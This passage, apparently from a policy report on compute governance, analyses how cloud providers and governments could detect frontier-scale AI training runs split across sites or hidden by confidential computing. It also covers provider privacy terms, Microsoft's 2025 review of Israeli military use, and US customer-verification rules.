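The comparison with banks is useful, but a training run is harder to split than a deposit because its parts have to share a model. Either one part passes its finished model to the next, or the parts run at the same time and keep exchanging updates. Both methods create traffic that a provider might notice.

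The amount of traffic a split run sends between sites depends on how well training works across distant sites, which has improved since 2024. Seferis and Fist could cite only small experiments, with models of up to a billion parameters and four servers of eight chips each. By 2026, Rahman was calibrating a simulator against a model with 72 billion parameters. In Rahman's simulations, training across many small sites is still possible at very large scale, but it becomes less efficient as sites are added, so the hardware it needs increases sharply. The simulations extrapolate well beyond any published experiment of this kind. Rahman's proposed countermeasures include whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

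A developer may also use several sites simply because few places have enough electricity for the largest runs. Rahman cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who thought it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre into a single 10-gigawatt system. A provider that owned all the sites could easily add up their computing use, but a host state with only a few of them on its territory could not.

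### Adding the pieces back together

Seferis and Fist presented their detection method at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier-scale run.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, traffic and energy use.
- They can verify who their customers are.
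- They can report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If the method forces it to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

The second assumption comes from the report by Heim and colleagues, which Fist co-wrote, so the report isn't independent support for it. The assumption still mostly holds up, because the method needs only allocation records and the traffic between servers, which even a bare-metal provider usually has.

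The first assumption is weaker. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host a whole frontier-scale run, but a split run also involves companies that can host only part of one, and the central body would have to hear from them too.

The method goes through one customer's jobs at a time:

1. Ask the customer what each job is. If the answer is training, accept it.
2. For every other job, work out the total compute, the compute per second and the data rate between servers.
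3. Compare the three numbers with set levels. If all three are above, treat the job as training. If only one or two are, treat it as potential training.
4. Add up the jobs that ran one after another.
5. Add up the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
6. Add up both kinds together. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, or the average rate is too high, send the customer for inspection.

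Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total compute level in step 3 at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so that the pieces of a split run still count. At 34 per cent utilisation and the rental prices used earlier, a customer reaches that level after spending about $1.6 million to $1.8 million.

They would set the rate so low that a developer staying under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, this works out as:

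10^26 FLOP ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

About 1,070 H100s could do that at full speed, or 3,100 at 34 per cent utilisation. Any customer that keeps that many chips busy would face an inspection, whatever it runs on them. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they think only a few companies can afford frontier training. But 3,100 H100s cost about $52 million to $61 million a year, and many companies that never train a frontier model could spend that much. Seferis and Fist don't estimate how many inspections would follow.

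Seferis and Fist go through each kind of split and argue that the method would catch it, but they did not test the method on real or simulated data. Their main argument is that disguise can only add activity. A tenant can run fake work alongside the training, but the total compute can't fall below what the training takes.

Rahman and Tajdari are only partly right to object that the method depends on each provider recognising what runs on its own chips, and that it "collapses" if tenants can disguise training. Steps 2 to 6 go by how much hardware a customer uses, which is very hard to hide, so a disguised run would still reach inspection. But so would every large service and research cluster, and inspectors would need some way to tell the training run from the rest. Disguise would make this harder, and a classifier that it had fooled would be of little help.

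Seferis and Fist note that the method fails when the parallel parts of a training run hardly communicate, because step 5 would then find too little traffic to link them. They thought such training unlikely at frontier scale, partly because experiments with it had been so small, but newer work has weakened that reason. If it became practical, they expect that governments might need evidence from the hardware itself.

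Step 6 requires shared reporting because it works only if someone has records from every provider. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. But all providers would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so someone would still have to work out which accounts and subsidiaries belong together. Seferis and Fist see the main difficulty as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common body and procedure. In the meantime, providers could exchange the information voluntarily.

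Banks already work under international standards of this kind. Heim and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering rules, which require financial institutions to keep records, check identities and act against illegal transfers.

### Resellers and sub-tenants

All of this assumes the provider knows who is using its chips. If the user rents them through a reseller, that knowledge is split between the provider and the reseller.

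| Party | Does it know who uses the chips? | What readings does it have? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Usually only the reseller's name | Power, and network traffic if it runs the switches |
| Reseller | Its own customer, who may also be reselling | Chip readings, if its software runs on the servers |
| Developer | Yes | All of its own chip readings and logs |

A reseller that passes on bare-metal servers may have no readings from them, so it could truthfully report the developer's name and chip-hours without knowing whether the chips had done any training. The operator could detect a large synchronous job but report it under the wrong company's name.

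The operator can use its network records to separate one group of 19,000 communicating chips from the rest of the reseller's hardware. It can then ask the reseller who was using those chips in those weeks, which the reseller should be able to tell from its own allocation records. The operator would need a contract term that obliges the reseller to reply, and the reseller would need the same term with its own customers in case one of them is also reselling.

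Joint projects raise a similar difficulty, because a form that asks for the name of "the developer" doesn't fit a run with two developers. Cursor, for example, says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

### Declaring and checking, with two providers

Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare their work to the provider, which then checks the declaration and follows up any doubts. Kimpson and colleagues' power simulations test the checking stage, because the operator declares inference and a tracker looks for training. When the training was undisguised, the tracker's detection rate came within 0.04 of the best that any test could have achieved on the simulated data.

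The procedure becomes harder when the tenant uses a second provider. Suppose the Brazilian developer from the earlier example rents 19,000 H100s for 90 days from the US provider in Norway, and another 19,000 from another provider in Canada. It tells both that it is running many small experiments.

| What the records show | Norway | Canada | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 19,000 | 19,000 | 38,000 |
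| FLOP at 34% utilisation | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| FLOP at 100% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

If both providers use the 34 per cent default, neither has a reason to look further, and only a central body with both sets of records would notice the total. If they assume 100 per cent, each flags the developer independently. The cautious assumption therefore protects against some splitting but causes more false alarms.

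Each provider then compares the declaration with its network records. Many small experiments should appear as many small groups of chips, with each group exchanging data internally. If the provider in Norway finds all 19,000 chips exchanging data as one group week after week, the declaration is wrong, and the provider should ask the developer to explain.

The developer might answer that it trained one model in Norway and a different one in Canada, each with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each run would then be below the threshold, and the chip totals would be the same as for one run split across both sites. Regular traffic between the sites would count against this explanation, but each provider sees only its own end of the connection. The central body could match the two ends if the providers reported traffic as well as chip-hours.

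Traffic between the sites wouldn't prove that they are working on the same training run either, since a developer may copy data between them for other reasons. The developer could show whether they are by sharing training logs and checkpoints from both sites, but these are customer content, and it may not want to share them with either provider.

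## What confidential computing hides and what it leaves visible

A developer that keeps its training logs private still has to trust the cloud provider, which runs the machines that hold them. Encryption has long protected stored data and data crossing a network. But a processor has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing also hides code and data from the machine's operator while the processor is using them. According to Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, it hides data from cloud operators, malicious administrators and the hypervisor.

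### Inside a confidential machine

The protection starts with the server's main processor. Some recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory they encrypt and close to the hypervisor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describe how an NVIDIA AI chip joins that machine:

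1. The provider switches the chip into confidential mode, which requires a reset. The chip's firmware wipes its memory and sets up a firewall against outside access.
2. The hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns the chip to it.
3. The chip's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the chip. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret even if somebody reads every message between them.
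4. The tenant checks that the chip is genuine and correctly set up (attestation).
5. The work begins. The chip can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver leaves encrypted data in an unprotected area. The chip copies it, decrypts it, does the calculation and returns an encrypted result.
6. When the tenant shuts the virtual machine down, the hardware destroys the keys.

The provider can read the unprotected area in step 5, but it finds only encrypted data. The hypervisor can't access the hardware slots that hold the keys. Each message also carries a tag, calculated from the key and a running counter, so the receiver can detect a message that an attacker has altered or resent.

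Attestation stops a provider from passing off a fake or tampered chip as a protected one. Every H100 has a private key burned into it at the factory, and NVIDIA destroys all other copies. The tenant's software sends the chip a random number so that an old response can't be reused. The chip returns the number with measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with a key that certificates trace back to the burned-in one. An NVIDIA service checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for that chip model and driver version.

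The tenant no longer has to trust the provider with its data, but it must trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and supplies the reference values, and Intel or AMD for the main processor. NVIDIA does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and the provider can still disconnect the tenant's power or network.

### Whether the protection reaches frontier scale

In the latest NVIDIA hardware, the protected unit has grown from one chip to a whole rack:

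| NVIDIA hardware | Largest unit that one protected environment can cover | Are links between its chips encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Server with 8 chips | No |
| B200 | Server with 8 chips | Yes |
| GB200, GB300 | None | Not applicable |
| Vera Rubin | Rack with 72 chips | Yes |

On the H100, H200 and B200, one confidential virtual machine covers the whole multi-chip unit. An H100 can also run alone in its own virtual machine. NVIDIA left the links between chips unencrypted in the eight-H100 setup to improve performance. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA describes a protected environment that spans the rack's processors, AI chips and connections.

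Confidential computing across eight B200 chips became available later than the B200 white paper suggests. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-chip mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA (2025) still allowed only one chip per virtual machine in release notes from the same month. A user later reported eight-chip B200 servers working with full link encryption in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers software now list the B200 as supported in this mode, as long as all the server's chips go to one virtual machine.

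The GB200 is the large gap in the table because its CPU, the Grace, has no confidential mode. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed the design before Arm had finished the feature. So a tenant on a site like Meta's, with 83,000 GB200 chips, could not use a confidential virtual machine.

Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, lists a "Confidential Bare Metal" mode for GB200 and GB300 racks as announced but not yet available. Tenants would have to build and secure the whole software stack themselves. The vendor gives few other details, so it is too early to say what the mode would hide from the cloud operator.

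The protection also depends on who made the chip. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out attaching TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to a confidential virtual machine.

A frontier-scale run needs many protected units working together. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 4,750 eight-chip servers, which would have to exchange gradients about once a second. In large clusters, network cards usually read and write the chips' memory directly, using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed that feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Every exchange between servers would have had to go through the main processor's memory, which would seriously hinder synchronous training.

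Vera Rubin should remove this obstacle, because NVIDIA designed it to encrypt connections both between chips and to other devices in the rack. NVIDIA estimates that 16,000 Rubin chips could train a model with 10 trillion parameters in a month. That is about 222 racks, and the tenant would still have to attest each one and encrypt the traffic between them.

There is little evidence on how much confidential computing slows training. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for Rubin but gives no figure alongside the claim. According to a reply on NVIDIA's forum, dedicated hardware in the B200 encrypts the links at close to full speed. The August 2025 release notes list a slowdown of up to 10 per cent on eight-chip H100 servers. But NVIDIA blamed one version of its communication library and fixed the problem in the next, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of encryption itself. A lasting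 10 per cent slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to 100 days, which many developers would probably accept.

Confidential computing could cover a frontier-scale run on the newest hardware, but so far only NVIDIA's claims support this. Tenants will be able to rent it from cloud providers. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

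### Which signs survive

Confidential mode affects three sources of chip readings differently.

Performance counters record events inside the chip in detail, mainly to help programmers speed up their code. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the chip disables them in full confidential mode because somebody could use them to infer what the chip is doing. This also means the tenant can't use them. A development mode leaves them on, but a chip in that mode fails attestation. The detailed profiling that Rahman and Tajdari rejected as too slow relies on these counters, so it would not work in full confidential mode.

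The server's management controller can ordinarily read a chip's temperature and performance counters. In confidential mode, the chip limits this access to an anonymous "card health-only" level. The white paper doesn't list which readings count as card health. They might include temperature, but probably not the chip's workload.

The nine basic readings in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier come through the chip's driver. NVIDIA does not list them as disabled under confidential computing, so the tenant can probably still read them. But the driver runs inside the protected machine, so the provider gets the readings only if the tenant passes them on.

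| Sign | Does the provider still have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity and payments | Yes | Sales and billing records sit outside the protected machine |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | The provider assigns the chips |
| Power drawn by racks | Yes | The provider's sensors measure it from outside |
| Chip's own power and clock readings | Only if the tenant shares them | They pass through the tenant's driver |
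| Traffic between servers: sender, receiver, volume and timing | Yes | The provider's switches carry it |
| Contents of that traffic | No, if the tenant encrypts it | The provider has no key |
| Traffic between chips in one machine | No | It doesn't cross the provider's switches |
| Memory assigned to the virtual machine | Yes | The hypervisor assigns it |
| How much of a chip's memory is in use | Only if the tenant shares it | The reading passes through the tenant's driver |
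| How busy the chip is | Only if the tenant shares it | The reading passes through the tenant's driver |
| Performance counters | No | The chip disables them |
| Size and timing of saved checkpoints | Yes, on the provider's storage | The provider has to store the files |
| Code, data and model in memory | No | The hardware encrypts them or blocks access |

Confidential computing leaves a provider with nearly the same signs that a bare-metal provider has, so a provider whose largest tenants already rent bare metal would lose little if they moved to confidential machines. A provider that runs its own software on the tenant's servers would lose much more, including the readings used by the most thoroughly tested classifier. It would have to classify the work from network records and power use. Classification from network records has been accurate on known training jobs, but the evidence for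 using a whole facility's power comes from simulations.

Power measurements could also become less useful on the hardware with the strongest protection. NVIDIA gives each Vera Rubin rack about six times as much energy storage as the previous generation, limits how fast its power draw can change, and describes software that adds or moves work to keep the draw from dropping. A sensor outside the rack would then record much weaker versions of the regular power swings that training produces.

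### Google's mining detector

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection already looks inside customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency mining, which intruders run on hijacked machines at the owner's expense. Its full release came in August 2022 (Peacock, 2022, *Announcing Virtual Machine Threat Detection now generally available to Cloud customers*).

Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* explains how the detector works:

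1. It reads a running machine's memory from the hypervisor, without pausing the machine. It does this once when the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that.
2. It collects the names of running programs, how much processor time each one uses, fingerprints of blocks of memory, the main processor's performance counters, and information about the machine code.
3. It compares these with known mining software, and searches the memory for patterns such as the fixed numbers that mining calculations use.
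4. It reports any match to the customer, with the program responsible if it can identify one.

The detector doesn't require the customer to install anything, and malicious software inside the machine has little chance of interfering with it. It is therefore good evidence that a provider with a hypervisor can routinely inspect workloads across its cloud.

Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection does not work on confidential machines. Google says it can't scan them because they protect their memory with cryptography. Google had also promised never to process memory from confidential machines when it announced the detector's preview in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*.

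Even without confidential computing, the detector would be a poor model for finding frontier-scale training:

- It doesn't support Arm-based processors, and the Grace processor in every GB200 server is one.
- A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to scan from.
- Customers can switch it off. It was optional during the preview, and is now on by default for organisations with a premium subscription. It protects customers from intruders, so Google has no reason to force it on them.
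- Miners tend to run known programs with recognisable numbers in them. A frontier developer writes much of its own code and shares the rest with thousands of companies that only fine-tune or serve models. A match would show that a tenant uses AI software, which the provider could guess from the chips it rents.

In a 2019 study cited by Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues recognised cryptocurrency mining from performance counters alone, without reading memory. They expected that miners could evade detection by mining more slowly, at some cost in profit. A provider couldn't use this method on NVIDIA chips in confidential mode, because the chips' counters are off.

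### Proving a compute total without showing the code

A tenant normally uses attestation to check the provider's hardware, but a government could also use it to check a statement from the tenant. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, providers might offer confidential computing so that customers can prove detailed properties of their work without revealing sensitive data.

For a training threshold, the procedure might look like this:

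1. The government and the developer agree on a small counting program, whose code is public.
2. The developer starts its confidential machines with that program alongside its own secret code. The hardware measures the software and signs the measurement.
3. The counting program adds up the compute and signs the total with a key that exists only inside the protected machine.
4. The government checks the signatures and adds the totals from all the machines. It sees the totals and the public program, but none of the developer's code or data.

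The program could calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text. In the forward step, a typical model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. The backward step takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. So:

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

A model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. This estimate covers only ordinary pre-training, so it would be incomplete under a rule that also counted reinforcement learning or generated data.

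The counting program would have to get the inputs from the developer's own code, which could misreport them. Measuring the chip directly would be safer, but confidential mode switches off the performance counters, the obvious tool for this. Turning them on requires development mode, which would make the chip fail attestation. A direct measurement would therefore need a new kind of counter that releases only a coarse total. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed needs no counter, but it gives the same upper limit that the provider could calculate from its bill.

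The developer also controls everything inside its virtual machine, including the operating system, so the counting program would have to run where the developer's software couldn't tamper with it. Otherwise, attestation would show that the right program had started, but not that its count was accurate.

Proving that a run stayed below a threshold is harder than proving how much computation a given machine did. The Brazilian developer from the earlier example could give a valid proof of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP done in Norway and leave out the chips in Canada. A government would need the providers' allocation records to know how many machines should have reported a total.

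Several sessions on the same machines could belong to one model or to several, and the provider can't tell which from network records. Each saved checkpoint could carry a signed running total, which the next session would load and add to. One long run would then have a single growing total, while two models would have separate totals. This would work only if the developer had no way to strip off the total and start again from zero.

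As a simpler option, a tenant could run a public classifier inside the protected machine and have it report only whether the chips are training. Attestation could help protect the classifier and its readings from tampering. The government would not learn from the result how large the run was.

The attestation vendors supply today is narrower than any of this. NVIDIA's covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA says customers can also check the drivers and the running workload against reference measurements. That could show which software is running, but it does not measure how much work the software has done. Proofs of training compute remain a proposal. Rahman and Tajdari mention two 2025 reports that evaluate workload attestation as an option.

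If somebody builds such a proof, it should be more trustworthy in a rented cluster than in one the developer owns. NVIDIA does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and a developer could attempt them on its own chips. A tenant never touches the hardware, so it would need the provider's help to cheat this way.

### What an order to the provider can reach

A government can order a provider to hand over a tenant's code or model, but the provider could copy only encrypted data from a confidential machine's memory. Once the tenant shuts the machine down, the keys no longer exist and only the tenant still has the content, so a later order to the provider wouldn't help either.

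The same order can still cover the tenant's identity and payments, the number of chips, the dates, the records of traffic between servers and the power readings, because none of these requires reading the tenant's memory. A government can also have a provider stop a run, since confidential computing does not protect against the provider cutting the power or the network.

Confidential computing may not hide stored data. It protects data in use, so the protection of a stored checkpoint depends on who holds the storage keys. Google's malware scanner, a companion to the mining detector, copies customers' disks and reads the files on them, but it doesn't support disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. If a developer trained on confidential machines but saved its checkpoints under the provider's keys, an order to the provider could still reach the finished model.

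The provider also controls whether confidential mode is available, since it has to switch the chips into that mode. It can't secretly switch the mode off, because the chips would then fail the tenant's attestation. But a government could openly require providers to offer confidential mode only up to a certain number of chips, or only to tenants that agree to report their compute.

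## What providers promise about customer privacy

A tenant that doesn't use confidential computing depends on the provider's contractual promise not to look at its code, data or model. The contract also sets out what the provider may do with its own records of the tenant's use. A government that wants providers to report large training runs would rely mainly on those records.

### Content and records

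Amazon's cloud business, AWS, last updated its customer agreement in June. AWS (2026) defines content as the software and data that a customer transfers to it, plus any results the customer computes from them. A trained model and its checkpoints are therefore content. AWS promises not to access or use content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

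The agreement has a second category, account information, which covers details that customers supply when they open or manage an account. AWS's own measurements, such as a tenant's chip-hours or the traffic between its servers, don't fit either definition. An older version of the agreement, on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had a category called "Service Attributes" that has no equivalent in the current one. AWS could process these attributes for billing, administration and support, and to investigate fraud, abuse or breaches of the agreement.

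According to AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, content also excludes the labels and access rules that customers attach to their servers. If a tenant labels a group of servers with the name of its next model, the promise about content does not protect that name. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of these labels.

AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) covers usage logs, but only as personal information. Google Cloud similarly defines its "Service Data" as personal information that it collects or generates while providing its services, including payments, settings and technical details of use. A large company's total chip-hours probably do not count as information about a person, so a corporate tenant probably gets little protection from either notice.

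A confidentiality clause could protect the tenant better. The October 2025 terms of Google Cloud (2025) require each side to protect information that the other discloses and that people would normally consider confidential. An order for 38,000 chips on particular dates would probably qualify. Google's measurements of the chips' activity are less certain to qualify, because the tenant didn't disclose them. The AWS agreement requires customers to protect AWS's confidential information, but has no matching clause for customers' confidential information.

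| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as content | Software and data the customer transfers, and the results it computes | Data that customers provide for processing |
| Stated uses of the provider's records | Billing, measuring and improving services, marketing, preventing fraud and abuse, legal duties | Billing, running and improving services, recommendations, preventing fraud and abuse, legal duties |
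| When the provider may look at content | To maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding order | Under its data processing terms, and when investigating possible breaches of its usage policy |
| Government demands | For content, tries to redirect them to the customer, objects to overbroad orders and notifies the customer if the law allows | For confidential information, tries to notify the customer first, with exceptions |

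Google promises to process customer data only under its data processing terms, but it reserves the right to review customers' data and applications when investigating a possible breach of its usage policy. It would have trouble exercising that right on a confidential machine. AWS's agreement has no such clause, although AWS says elsewhere that its staff may access customer data remotely if necessary to prevent fraud and abuse.

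These are the default terms, and a frontier developer may well have different ones. Google's published terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate version. A customer can also sign an addendum that replaces the usual purposes for which Google uses Service Data. A tenant spending more than $150 million on one training run has a strong incentive to negotiate, and the resulting contract is rarely public.

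### Would classifying a tenant's work fit the terms?

To classify work for a government, a provider has to collect readings, run a classifier on them and report the result. Collecting the readings is the easiest step to justify, since providers already count chip-hours for billing and watch their networks for faults. Power readings would be harder to justify if the provider took them more often than maintenance requires.

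Google tells customers that it uses algorithms to recognise patterns in Service Data, so a classifier that detects training runs would not be a new kind of processing. But it would have to serve one of the purposes Google lists, and the closest is detecting fraud, abuse and security risks that could harm customers or the public. A provider could argue that an unreported frontier-scale run is a security risk. The tenant would reply that it rented AI chips to train AI models, and that doing so is not abuse. Without a law on the subject, the tenant seems to have the better argument.

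A reporting law would change this even if it applied only to developers. AWS requires customers to obey all laws that apply to their use of its services, so a tenant that concealed a reportable run would also breach its contract. AWS says the purposes of its records include enforcing its agreements, and it could suspend the tenant for a material breach.

Reporting to a government is the hardest step to justify under the terms. Both companies allow themselves to disclose records to comply with the law, or to protect other people's rights, property and safety or security. A provider might cite the second reason to defend a single report about a dangerous project, but using it for a routine list of every tenant that trained a large model would be a stretch.

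A provider could avoid the argument by writing the rule into its contract. Google already bans cryptocurrency mining without its written approval and may suspend a customer immediately for breaking the ban. A similar clause could require tenants to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to let the provider check and report it. Google also forbids customers from creating several accounts that act as one to avoid fees or usage limits. A similar ban could cover tenants that split a run between accounts to stay below a reporting threshold.

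Google keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days, though it may keep billing and security records longer. If a government asked about a 90-day run a year after it ended, Google would probably still have the invoices but might have deleted the technical readings. A reporting rule would therefore need to specify how long providers must keep those readings.

### What a law overrides and what a provider can change

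Laws override these privacy promises mostly through exceptions in the providers' own terms. AWS's promise about content has an exception for "the law or a binding order of a governmental body", and AWS doesn't specify which government. In the same clause, AWS promises to warn customers about such orders for their content, but it makes no similar promise about usage records, so a tenant might never learn that AWS had reported its chip-hours.

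Providers can also change many of the terms without a law:

| Promise | Effect of a law or order | Can the provider change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS does not access or disclose content | AWS may do both to comply | Yes, as soon as it posts a new agreement |
| AWS protects personal information it has already collected | AWS may release it to comply | Not to weaken it materially, unless it tells customers and gives them a choice |
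| Google protects confidential information | Google may disclose it under legal process | Yes, normally 30 days after it posts the change |
| Google limits its processing of customers' personal data | Google may change the limits if the law requires it | Not to widen the processing, under its standard data terms |

Google's terms let customers leave if they dislike a change, and AWS's customers may end their agreement at any time, but leaving would be expensive for a tenant halfway through a training run. Changing a negotiated contract would normally require both parties' consent, so the largest tenants are probably the hardest to bind with a new policy. But they are also the ones a government would most want to cover. A law could apply to them during the contract, whereas the provider might have to wait for the renewal.

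Providers have more freedom to end a contract than to look at content. AWS may terminate an agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", but a government can obtain content only through a legal requirement or a binding order. Under the default terms, an informal request could therefore be enough for AWS to cut off a tenant, but it would not let AWS read the tenant's files.

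### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

A 2025 dispute over Microsoft's services to the Israeli military tested how much a provider can learn about a customer's purpose without reading its content. Employees and the press had raised concerns that the military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that this first review had found no evidence that the services had been used this way, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

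Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported, citing several people, that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a formal review, with technical help from a consulting firm.

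Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the results on 25 September. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

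Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not name the unit, but The National (2025) cites a Guardian report that it was Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

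### What business records can show about purpose

Microsoft did not explain why the second review found what the first had missed. One likely reason is that the second review had a specific claim to check, since Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise". The reviewers then took about six weeks to find supporting evidence in the company's records.

The storage and AI records that Smith mentioned show how much the ministry used and where, but they would not distinguish recorded phone calls from satellite images of the same total size. The Guardian's sources identified the data as phone calls. A provider checking for a frontier-scale run would have the same difficulty finding out which model a tenant was training. It could recognise the training itself more easily than a store of phone recordings, which looks much like any other large archive.

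Smith did not say how much the reviewers learned from emails and messages. For AI training, these could be as useful as any classifier. A provider's engineers have to discuss a cluster of tens of thousands of chips with the tenant before they can build it, and they will often learn what the tenant wants it for. AWS and Google list communications such as support requests among the records they keep. A provider could search these without opening any customer files, but a tenant trying to hide a run would be careful about what it wrote.

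Microsoft could act on incomplete evidence because it was enforcing its own terms. Smith described the decision as the company's own and did not claim to have confirmed all of the Guardian's report. A government would presumably need stronger proof, such as the developer's training logs, to fine a developer for an unreported run.

Cutting off a customer may also move the work elsewhere. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to AWS, according to a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. A developer might find it harder to move a frontier-scale run, because few companies have tens of thousands of spare chips on one network.

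### The commercial objection

Providers have a financial interest in customers believing that their work is private. When announcing the results of the Israeli review, Smith described customer privacy as a source of "business value" because it lets customers trust the service. If customers suspect that a provider is watching their work for a government, some may move to a competitor or build their own data centres. Heim and colleagues accept part of this argument, warning that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. They do not estimate how much business providers would lose.

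Developers also worry about trade secrets, and keeping providers away from customer content protects these only partly. The provider's network and storage records can still reveal the length of each training cycle and the rough size of the model. This information would be useful to a competitor, and the provider may be one. Google trains its own models while renting chips to Anthropic. The AWS agreement expressly allows AWS to develop products that compete with its customers'. Google restricts access to Service Data to people who need it for their work, but its notice also permits internal business analysis and combining the data with information from its other products.

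Heim and colleagues reply that oversight would cover only the few customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and would rely largely on data that providers already have. Governments also impose much broader duties on other companies. Airlines check passengers' identities and keep records, and some countries require telecom companies to retain data on their customers' communications. Cloud providers already have to detect and report child sexual abuse material, which can require them to examine content and so learn far more about a customer than they would from a chip-hour total.

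This reply is strong if a government wants only the names and chip-hours of very large tenants, because the bill already contains both, and outsiders can often guess the scale from press reports and company announcements. It is weaker for classification, which requires the provider to analyse network traffic or power use for months. The resulting records could reveal a developer's methods and the timing of its next model.

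The privacy of small customers is a weaker objection, because the provider can exclude those customers before it classifies anything. Privacy advocates also do not always oppose providers' checks on customers. EFF, a US digital rights group, called Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit a positive step against surveillance.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the industry develop common privacy standards, which could also keep a provider from losing customers to less strict competitors. A standard might require a provider to keep classifier results away from the staff who build or sell its own models. The provider could report only the tenant's name, its chip-hours and whether the work looked like one large training run, and withhold the underlying traffic and power records unless the government obtained an order for them.

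## What the provider's home state can require: the United States

US law can override the privacy promises of Amazon, Google and Microsoft because all three companies have their headquarters in the United States. Two attempts to make cloud operators check for very large training runs, one in Washington and one in California, failed to become law. The rule that did take effect, in November 2026, restricts who may rent large numbers of chips abroad.

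### Two attempts that failed

In January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers who rented US servers under false names.

Executive Order 14110 extended the idea to AI in October 2023. Besides the reports it required from developers, it told Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024. Under it, a provider would have had to:

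- run an identity-checking programme for foreign customers, and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same
- report to Commerce, normally within 15 days, once it knew that a foreign customer's order could result in the training of such a model
- include details of the run, such as the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip

Until Commerce set its own technical test, the order covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That speed takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example peak at about 3.8 × 10^19, so a foreign tenant could have crossed 10^26 operations in 90 days on a cluster below the order's speed threshold.

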